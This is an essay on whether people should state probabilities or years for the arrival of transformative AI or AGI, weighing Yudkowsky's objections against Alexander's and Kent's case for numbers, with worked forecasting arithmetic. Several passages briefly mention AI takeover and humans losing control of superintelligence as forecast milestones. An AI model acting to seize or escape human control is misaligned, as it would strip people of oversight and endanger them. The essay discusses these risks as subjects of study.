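# Should people state probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive? The arguments, the evidence and the costs

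## What an AI timeline is and what it means to state one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done that yet. An AI timeline is a person's expectation of when one will, whether or not they have stated it. People who work on the risks of AI talk about timelines a lot, because the time they have left affects which research they should start, which laws they should press for, and whether they should train students who won't be ready to contribute for six years. They often give a year ("2032") or a probability by a year ("30% by 2030"), but people disagree about whether they should.

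Many people instead give timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so either could come first. A company might have AGI for a year or two before much changed outside the company, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform an economy. People also disagree about what counts as AGI, so Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, prefers the term "human-level AI". She acknowledges that it sounds vaguer but considers that an advantage, because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

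People may also have other milestones in mind. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi listed six in *Quickly, There's No Time*: a system with some particular capability, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Even a named milestone can be ambiguous. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote that month that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon remarked that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

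The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, having short timelines meant seeing a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while having long timelines meant seeing no evidence that it would arrive within 30. She points to a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to justify a chance above 10% by 2036. In the circles she writes about, expecting such AI in 2036 now counts as having long timelines.

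### Five separate acts

"Having timelines" can mean any of five things, and the dispute often runs them together.

Almost anyone who makes plans has an implicit expectation about timing, which shows in what they do, such as starting a long training programme or not bothering with a pension. A reader who commented on Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, and replied "not in our lifetimes". The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how people can hold an expectation confidently without putting a percentage on it.

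Forming a number in private takes more work than having an intuition, because the person has to pick an event, a deadline and a probability, and may discover that they had not settled any of them. Publishing it is a separate decision, because it will reach people who do not share the intuition and may not remember which event the number refers to.

The AI Futures Project, a group of professional forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, announced tentative plans in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) to publish a new forecast every quarter. One of its simpler methods, from August 2026, estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The group estimates how much AI speeds up programmers today, how quickly that gain is growing, and how large it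 would be when the Automated Coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, put the present speed-up at 2 times and the final one at 20 times. The method measures growth in the speed-up minus one, which therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months and ends in the spring of 2028. Surveys of employees at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months. Changing that one guess by a month and a half moves the result about six months earlier, to late 2027.

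Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly because two researchers he respects thought it was longer. So even professionals read other people's forecasts, which is the fifth act and surely the most common. Published forecasts are therefore partly based on one another, and a reader who finds several in agreement has less independent evidence than it seems.

An objection to one of these acts may not apply to the others. If newspapers misreport published years, that is a reason to publish differently or not at all, but people can still write a number in a private notebook. A person who gets anxious at every new forecast can stop reading them and still keep an estimate for planning her savings. The argument that professional forecasters would do more good in another job applies to a few careers and doesn't settle what to tell a relative who asks. Refusing to publish an estimate also doesn't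 remove the expectation behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, refuses to name years but still has to decide what is worth doing this year.

### What one forecast looks like from several sides

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, from January 2027, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The probability that it arrives in 2027 is then 10%. It can arrive in 2028 only if it does not arrive in 2027, so the probability for 2028 is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The probability for 2029 is 8.1%, and it keeps falling each year after that. The modal (most likely) year is therefore 2027.

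The median year, by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is much later. The probability that transformative AI has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ. It falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, which is about 6.6 years, or the summer of 2033. The probability of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and there is a 12% chance that it takes more than twenty years. This forecaster could truthfully answer "2027", "2033" or "probably within ten years, though 2047 wouldn't shock me", and a listener might not realise that all three answers describe the same forecast.

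According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at a runaway pace) moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were working on *AI 2027*. They kept the scenario centred on 2027 because it was still his modal year (the single year he thought most likely), and because changing it would have been annoying.

If 2027 passes without the event and the forecaster still thinks in January 2028 that the annual chance is 10%, her modal year becomes 2028 and her median becomes the summer of 2034. Each year without the event makes both dates a year later. This looks like a retreat to an onlooker, but she has not changed her mind about the annual chance. It is easier to miss that a forecaster who never moves her date is growing steadily more confident that the event is close. If she still gives the summer of 2033 as her median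 in January 2030, and still treats the annual chance as constant from then on, that chance is now nearly 18%. If she gives the same date in January 2032, it is more than a third.

A constant annual chance is a simplification. Most people are unsure what the annual chance is, so for them each year without transformative AI is evidence that it is lower. Someone who thinks 18% and 2% are equally likely to be the true annual chance also starts at 10% for the coming year. After five years without transformative AI, she should think 2% more likely than 18%, and her chance for the next year falls below 7%. Her median arrival date should move later by more than a year with each such year.

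One way to judge people who forecast transformative AI is by their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so judging a forecaster's calibration requires looking at their record on many other questions.

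A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common one, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the probability and squares the difference, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 10% probability that transformative AI would arrive in 2027 scores 0.81 if it does and 0.01 if it does not. If she really believes 10%, her expected score is 0.09 when she says so, 0.10 when she says zero and 0.25 when she says 50%, so she does best by stating what she believes. A forecaster who says only that transformative AI feels close cannot be scored. Some forecasts about nearer events can already be graded, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months.

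### How far apart current statements are

The latest figures from three widely quoted sources differ by more than two decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's median year for it is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on forecasting questions, gave 2047. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and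 colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that, working alone, a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has some 1,900 forecasters on its question about the first "general AI system", which makes no assumption about slowdowns. One copy of the question list from July 2026 shows a median of November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036, while another copy from the same month shows a median of October 2032. The milestone includes a two-hour test, described in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human through text, images and audio.

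Only part of that gap is real disagreement. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century and that the panel agrees it has. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by one half gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which would put the unconditional median somewhere in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions. The AI Futures Project's years leave out the possibility that governments or companies hold development back, so they will prove too early if that happens. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen at the fastest technically feasible pace. Its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming the opposite. If professional forecasters can lose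 track of such a large condition, a reader who sees only the year is unlikely to work it out.

The dates of the forecasts matter as well. The expert panel answered half a year before METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. That estimate moved Lifland and colleagues more than any other single piece of evidence. Their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. He had changed his mind, whereas the median in the constant-chance example drifts without any change of mind. After reading the same report, thezvi did not go as far and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

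The change is harder to see on Metaculus. In August 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, about seven years away. By the following July, the median was either four or six years away, depending on the copy consulted. Forecasters had come to expect a shorter wait in both copies, although in one the median date had moved three months later. None of these sources has earned much deference. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable.

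People disagree about what to do with such expectations. Some think people should not name years, because a stated number may be worse than the intuition behind it, mislead those who hear it and harm those who dwell on it. Others think that people act on some expectation anyway, and should state it as a probability so that others can check, compare and correct it. Still others think dates deserve less attention in any form, because much of the useful work is the same whether transformative AI is five years away or twenty.

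## The case for not naming years

The best-known refusal to name a year is in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where it takes up a few sentences of a very long essay. The essay is a series of mostly imaginary conversations with people who use facts about brains or evolution to work out when AGI will arrive. Its main target is the Bio Anchors report, which gave a median year of 2050 in 2020 and was commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Late in the essay, a character called Humbali, who thinks humility requires everyone to move their estimates towards 2050, asks whether Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than that.

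Yudkowsky considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he fears that, if he relied on the probabilities, they would be "stupider" than the intuitions. He also worries that voicing his feelings about timing may be unwise. In his experience, timelines "are not great for one's mental health", and other people seem to him more vulnerable to this harm than he is.

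He makes four claims there and supports some much better than others. In the one about mental health, he describes his own experience and his impression of other people's, so the claim needs evidence about those people more than it needs an argument.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives another reason for keeping quiet. If he thought a technique was promising, he wouldn't mention it to win an argument, because he doesn't want AGI to come sooner. A forecaster whose date depends on such a technique can't defend the date without drawing attention to the technique. In a discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant described a related worry. The participant recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that openness would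 draw people into AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. The participant named nobody, so this is weak evidence about how common the fear was.

### Bad anchors

Yudkowsky gives no argument at the point where he claims that naming years harms thinking, but much of his essay argues for something similar. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. As Yudkowsky tells it, Moravec concluded that strong AI would arrive around then. Yudkowsky objects that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to make the date unreliable. Humbali, a character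 in the essay, still wants to start from 2010 and put wide margins around it. Yudkowsky replies that thinking about the figure is making Humbali stupider, because he keeps adjusting it instead of looking for another way to approach the problem.

Yudkowsky may have been unfair to Moravec. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach human-equivalent computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Christiano read him as predicting large effects from AI sometime between those years. Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's 1988 book and found a prediction that personal computers would reach human-equivalent power in 40 years, which would be 2028. In November 2026 that doesn't look like a foolish date for AGI. A bad calculation can still produce a good date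 by luck, and Yudkowsky allowed for that when he told his imaginary Moravec that strong AI might arrive in 2010 anyway.

The argument is also narrower than the claim, because it concerns dates that come from a bad calculation, and someone who says "about 2032, I suppose" hasn't made one. Naming a year would harm her only if she remembered it and reasoned from it afterwards. Yudkowsky comes closest to arguing this when he cites a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. He suspects that people choose thirty years because it sounds reasonable. If so, a person who guesses a year may mistake a convention for her own judgement. But he offers little support for the rule, citing only the 2020 report and a 1993 speech by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and he suspects that Vinge chose the figure as a deliberate reference to Platt.

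### The flying ball

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky explains more fully why a stated probability may be worse than the feeling behind it. He advises against trying to catch a ball by writing down a probability for each place it might land, revising the probabilities at every glance and calculating the best instructions for your muscles. The brain has good machinery for catching balls, and that machinery doesn't work in words. If a fielder made up probabilities, they might well be worse than his gut feeling.

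Probability theory still applies to the fielder if he ignores it. If his choices don't fit any consistent set of probabilities, he will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Yudkowsky compares the laws of probability to physics, in that they govern the catch but require too much calculation to use. He thinks catching the ball matters more than being consistent, since beliefs can agree with one another perfectly and still be wrong.

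Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is "Numbers should come from numbers." He thinks a probability based on counting or measuring is worth having, because people are terrible statisticians and almost any numerical basis will beat a vague feeling. But someone who has only a feeling and calls it "one in a thousand" may start to believe that events she describes this way really happen about one time in a thousand, and human brains are not that well calibrated. In his own writing he generally preferred "maybe", "probably" and "surely".

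His example of the damage came from a conference on global catastrophic risks. Physicists were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and had published papers showing that it couldn't destroy the world. A speaker said there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that those papers contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying the two gives at least a one in a million chance of destruction. With nearly seven billion people alive at the time, that meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths, which sounds like a good reason not to switch on the collider.

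Yudkowsky had no objection to the same worry in words: the papers might be wrong, and then who knows what would happen. He saw three harms in the invented odds:

- They gave very shaky reasoning an undue air of authority.
- They hid the consequences of applying the same rule elsewhere, since nobody can be absolutely certain that any new physics experiment is safe. He thought people would remember more relevant history if they debated whether to ban all such experiments.
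- They created the illusion that another physics paper could lower the odds and settle the matter. No paper can do that when the argument starts from the possibility that papers are wrong.

He suspected that the speaker would have produced the same figures whatever physicists had published, and jokingly gave this a probability of 75%.

An invented year for AGI can acquire the same air of authority. It can also narrow the discussion in a similar way, if people argue over whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2033 and forget to ask what they should do while they don't know. The complaint that no evidence can change the odds fits AI forecasts less well. Lifland's median moved by about three years after a single report from METR, so at least some forecasters respond to what they learn.

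Yudkowsky also found an inconsistency in his own views. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did. Yet he doubted that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left this unresolved rather than choose a convenient number, which he compared to scribbling on two maps until they agree. He noticed the inconsistency only because he had tried to put numbers on his feelings, and he accepts that this is a real benefit of trying.

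Another benefit he mentions is that writing down probabilities helps people spot the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one part of it. Timelines seem particularly prone to this. Someone might feel about 40% sure of "AGI by 2030" and about 50% sure of "AI takes over AI research and AGI follows by 2030". The second can't be more likely than the first, but they may never notice the mistake until they write both numbers down.

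### How well trained is the intuition?

The comparison with a fielder overstates how much practice a forecaster has had. A professional fielder has caught thousands of balls and found out within seconds whether he judged each one correctly, but nobody has seen AGI arrive even once. Yudkowsky answers that people gradually learn which kinds of assumption tend to fail. When Humbali asks how he tells a serious doubt from a silly one, he cites the times he and others before him were proved wrong. That experience is a kind of training, but the feedback comes slowly and from problems other than forecasting AGI.

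Yudkowsky's early dates don't inspire much confidence in his intuitions. In 1999, aged nineteen, he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for the arrival of an AI that improves itself far beyond human level, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, without obviously learning from them. Yudkowsky replies to this sort of criticism that his current argument is different and should be judged separately. That's fair for the argument, but his record is still relevant when he asks others to trust intuitions over numbers.

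Yet he draws a lesson from 1999 that favours naming years. Naming a year may have harmed his thinking at nineteen, but because he had given plain dates, he could see that he was wrong and correct his thinking. He contrasts this with people whose medians come from equally bad reasoning but who protect themselves from embarrassment by putting wide probability distributions around them.

A fielder gets feedback during the catch as well as after it, so he doesn't need to know where the ball will land. He can reach the right spot by running so that the ball stays in roughly the same place in his view. If he took one look, shut his eyes and ran to where he expected the ball to land, he would usually miss, and calculating more carefully from that one look wouldn't help much. A feeling that AGI will come around 2032 is a guess at the landing spot, whether or not it is spoken. The comparison therefore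 gives little support to trusting a private sense of the year, but it does support watching developments closely and being ready to adapt, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends.

A percentage based on an unreliable intuition has the same faults as the intuition, and people may add errors when they turn it into a number. The number is better than the intuition only if working it out leads people to correct enough mistakes, and finding out whether it does takes experiments.

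### When to throw an estimate away

Yudkowsky was harsher in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thinks forecasters should discard a bad estimate, but they usually keep it and attach warnings. He illustrates this with a joke law by which the IQ someone needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the law is true, the smartest people alive have an IQ of 190, and destroying the world currently takes 200, the gap will close in 15 years. If it takes 191, the gap will close in 18 months, and if it takes 230, in 60 years. Nobody has any idea what the true requirement is, so a date based on a guess is worthless even if the rest of the calculation is perfect. Averaging several guesses and putting a wide margin around the result doesn't help, because none of the guesses has any connection with the true requirement.

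Yudkowsky would like to give the forecast credit for its wide margin, which most readers would think made it more honest. But he thinks that a huge, careful report full of alternative calculations will probably lead readers to give the whole thing more authority. The report lists many possible errors, which he thinks should have led to the decision to "throw out this whole deal and start over". He wants the model gone so that it can't influence anyone's thinking.

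He gives no evidence about how readers respond, and his advice only works if people can tell a worthless calculation from a merely poor one. His clearest example of a worthless one is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks that comparing a brain's computation with a machine's is no better. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the essay, disagreed. He argued that growth in computing power accounts for more of AI's progress than growth in the number of people working on it, so forecasters should make it central. If Shulman is right, a forecast based on computing power may be rough, but it contains useful information that a forecast based on watts does not. Much of the disagreement is about how far computing power drives AI progress, and a general principle about numbers can't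 settle that.

A forecaster who discards a calculation also still has to make decisions such as whether to start a long degree. She is left to make them with whatever she believed before, which may come from years of hearing other people say 2050.

Yudkowsky concedes that people's plans give more weight to some futures than to others, and so reveal probabilities whether people admit it or not. If he had no implicit distribution, he says, he would only be acting incoherently. He admits that his own behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050". He also says that he tries to shift his timelines a little later because events have run slower than he guessed, which means adjusting a quantity even if he never states it.

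He doesn't object to every statement that names a year. He writes that, on his model, if people destroy the world with a method as inefficient as the present way of training AI, it will probably happen "before say 2040(???)". He also praises Vinge for putting an estimate in a serious and sensible way in 1993, when Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He seems content with a loose range outside which the forecaster would be surprised. He objects to taking a median like 2050 from a model when nobody has good reason to think the model is connected to the world.

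### Planning for two years' warning

Yudkowsky recommends that, instead of naming a date, people adopt a "general policy which doesn't get more than two years of warning", and even less if they aren't watching closely. He bases this on the history of aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. Two years before the first of each, he says, some people thought they were fifty years away, while others had declared them imminent decades too early. He exempts people who know something important about how AGI will be built that the rest of the world doesn't, but he expects them to prove it with bold predictions about the nearer future.

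He doesn't spell out how to follow the policy, but it would mean sorting plans by how long they take. Governments that need four years to negotiate a treaty can't wait for a clear sign and have to start now. An organisation that could move its staff to urgent work within three months can wait longer. Neither decision requires a date. The policy is less useful to someone considering a ten-year research project. Under it, she shouldn't count on a warning, but the project makes sense only if she has a reasonable chance of getting ten years. She can't judge that without estimating the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a given year, whether or not she states it.

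One reader of the essay explained its point with an analogy to Russian roulette. Every Thanksgiving you have to put a revolver to your head and pull the trigger. The number of bullets in it depends in a complicated way on technology and society, including how much people know about AI and how many AI chips Google owns. You can spend your effort calculating the year of your death or escaping the game, and the reader thought the calculation was almost useless.

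A simpler example shows why the year would remain unknown even after a perfect calculation. Suppose that once a year a player spins the cylinder of a six-chambered revolver holding one round, then pulls the trigger. Her chance of dying is exactly one in six each year she is still alive, and nobody can learn anything more about the gun. As with any constant annual chance, the first year is the most likely, but a guess of the first year will be wrong five times out of six. The median is the fourth year, yet she has a 16% chance of surviving ten pulls. Naming the fourth year would tell her family very little about when she will die, even though it is the correct median.

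Her family would still want to know that the chance is one in six. At those odds almost any escape plan is worth trying immediately, but at one in 6,000 she might reasonably finish her degree first. The reader who proposed the comparison admitted that escape plans might depend on the timeline. The comparison is therefore a good argument against naming a single year but a weak one against stating an annual chance. AI also differs from a revolver because new systems and research results appear between Thanksgivings, and anyone who follows them can revise the odds.

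### What he has said more recently

Yudkowsky's statements from 2025 are similar. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) warn that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans, would end humanity. The book's blurb puts its arrival on a timescale of "years or decades". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the one easy call they make is that people would lose control of it by default. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes them as saying that it could arrive in "two or five years" and that they would be surprised if it were more than 20 years away. This wording resembles Vinge's and fits any date from 2027 to 2045.

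Yudkowsky was blunter in the discussion he started that December. He said that for as long as people had been trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", he had been yelling at them to stop. He thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. He summed up his reply to the Bio Anchors report as "I don't know" and neither do you. He added that if anyone insisted on a direction, the report's timelines were too long.

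Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* objected that Yudkowsky had implied much more than this. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. The participant estimated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028, and generously read "a fair chance" as one half, which gives a median of late 2028. Neither statement is good evidence of what he believed. A "fair chance" could be 30% or 70%, and a bet on the end of the world is hard to interpret because nobody can collect afterwards. But because he hadn't named a year, people inferred a date from these statements, and it was vaguer than one he could have given them.

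Yudkowsky has given a number when the question was precise and the answer was only a few years away. Participants in the same discussion mention that he gave a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard that year, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. Giving a number evidently didn't ruin his intuition, and it let other people compare his forecast with Christiano's.

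Yudkowsky's claim that timing stays hard to predict until the end is near is harder to check. By November 2026 some informed people thought the end was very near, and thezvi reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Others still disagreed widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence next year, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040. These are different milestones, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. This disagreement fits Yudkowsky's claim, but disagreement at almost any other time would fit it too. Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the world needs a sensible plan whichever of them is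 right, and anyone expecting at most two years' warning would want one too.

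## The case for stating numbers

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing 100 balls and counting. There is no such test for "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030." Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends stating non-frequentist probabilities, which don't describe how often something happens in a long series of trials, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). His examples include people landing on Mars before 2050 and AI destroying humanity this century. He doesn't discuss arrival dates for AGI, but his arguments apply to them too.

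### Words and percentages

Alexander imagines that space agencies hire experts to assess whether people can reach Mars by 2050. The experts have no mathematical model, but everything they examine is harder than they expected, and their leader reports that a landing is very unlikely. "Very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. She could invent a phrase for each degree of unlikeliness and teach everyone what it means, or she could say "about 5%". An agency might plan quite differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

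In 1951, an official American intelligence forecast called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the man, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all worked on the sentence, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, a disagreement they had not noticed when they agreed to the wording.

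In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much less on most other expressions. In a later test, military officers also differed widely in how they read the same words. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer writes in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* that ambiguous wording makes it easier for readers to find their own opinions in a report. Readers can easily do the same with a forecast such as "AGI could plausibly arrive soon."

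A sceptic can reply that a scale with a hundred steps is no use to someone who can only tell five apart. Kent found this out himself. He first matched odds to eleven phrases, decided that the distinctions were sharper than the evidence allowed, and cut the list to five:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
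| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent wanted analysts to keep expressing probabilities in words, but with fixed meanings. Colleagues he called "poets" thought this gave language a bogus precision, and warned that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted that they had a point, and his scheme never caught on. It also had no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent noticed, too, that analysts who call a 30% chance of something important "improbable" sound far more dismissive than they mean to. "AGI probably won't arrive by 2030" and "there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030" can express the same belief, but only the second is likely to worry readers.

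Alexander answers the charge of false precision by citing studies in which people who use probabilities are often well calibrated. However, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by some 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. A percentage conveys a speaker's belief more exactly, but the belief may still be wrong. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. Researchers would find it much harder to detect overconfidence, or to show that training reduced it, if every official had answered "a serious possibility".

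### What "50%" leaves out

Another common objection is that giving a percentage implies knowledge that nobody has. Alexander replies that the number describes only the balance between outcomes. He imagines a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two possible results someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The right probability of heads is 50% in every case. He thinks ordinary language works the same way. A philosopher who has spent his life on the question and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure" when asked if there is a God. The answer doesn't show how much thought went into it, but anyone who wants to know can ask.

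But the two coins differ once someone tosses them. Suppose the biased coin has either two heads or two tails. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next is still 50% for the fair coin but 100% for the biased one. Two people who both give AGI an even chance by 2035 can differ in the same way. One may move to 80% after a single surprising result while the other barely moves. Anyone deciding whether to wait for more evidence would like to know which of them she is listening to. She can find out in conversation, as Alexander suggests, but a newspaper reader usually can't.

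### Forecasters with a record

Alexander's most persuasive evidence is the work of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and make money on prediction markets. Suppose the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Unlike 38%, that figure comes from a well-calibrated team, is similar to what other good forecasters would arrive at on their own, and changes sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better over the long run than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call the figure the chance of impeachment. He says anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

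All of that evidence comes from questions that resolve soon and often. Political forecasters can answer many questions in a year, check their results and adjust. They may also do well because the same causes keep recurring, so one impeachment is some guide to the next. AGI hasn't arrived before, and nobody knows whether people who are good at forecasting politics are looking at the right causes. Alexander lists 17% for impeachment, 66% for Mars and 20% for AI killing everyone before 2100, and tells readers to treat all three as probabilities, but only the impeachment question resembles those on which the team earned its reputation.

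A good forecasting record on other subjects is still some reason to trust a person's forecasts about AGI. A forecaster who is wildly overconfident about next year's elections probably won't become careful about AGI. But this is only a reason to listen to particular people, and Alexander accepts that most of his readers would produce worse numbers than Samotsvety.

Alexander also rejects the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. The report points to the expert's reasons, which anyone can read. But the comparison makes AI forecasting look more settled than it is, because AI forecasters lack the broad agreement found among climatologists. They often disagree even about what kind of event they are forecasting.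 If one person says 20% by 2035 because she expects a steady build-up of computing power, and another says 60% because he expects a sudden invention, they won't learn much by arguing about the percentages.

In his last argument, Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, which means they do know something. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Weighing such things will lead them to a probability, which they can state without claiming to be experts.

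The rule that someone who knows nothing should say 50% fails for dates. They would have to give 50% to AGI before 2030 and 50% to AGI before 2100, which leaves no chance of it first arriving in the seventy years between. Alexander doesn't need the rule, since nobody is that ignorant. His assumption that people settle on one particular probability is harder to defend. Someone may be sure that 2% is too low for AGI by 2030 and 80% is too high, but have no reason to prefer 20% to 35%.

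### Ranges of probability and wide distributions

Someone who can't settle on a single probability could give a range, such as "between 10% and 40%", which philosophers call an imprecise probability. A range is more honest about what she hasn't settled, but it can leave her unable to decide. Suppose she is considering a course that takes 7 units of effort and gives her a benefit worth 10 units if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. At a 10% chance of AGI by then, she can expect to gain 2 units. At 40%, she can expect to lose 1. To decide, she has to pick a number or adopt some further rule, such as assuming the worst. But she now knows that her decision depends only on whether the chance is above or below 30%.

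Ranges are also hard to grade. If AGI arrives by 2030, the Brier score for "10% to 40%" could be anything from 0.81 to 0.36, and a forecaster who says "0% to 100%" has ruled nothing out. These ranges reflect one person's indecision. When a report gives the lowest and highest figures from several forecasters, the range describes their disagreement, and each of them may have given a precise number.

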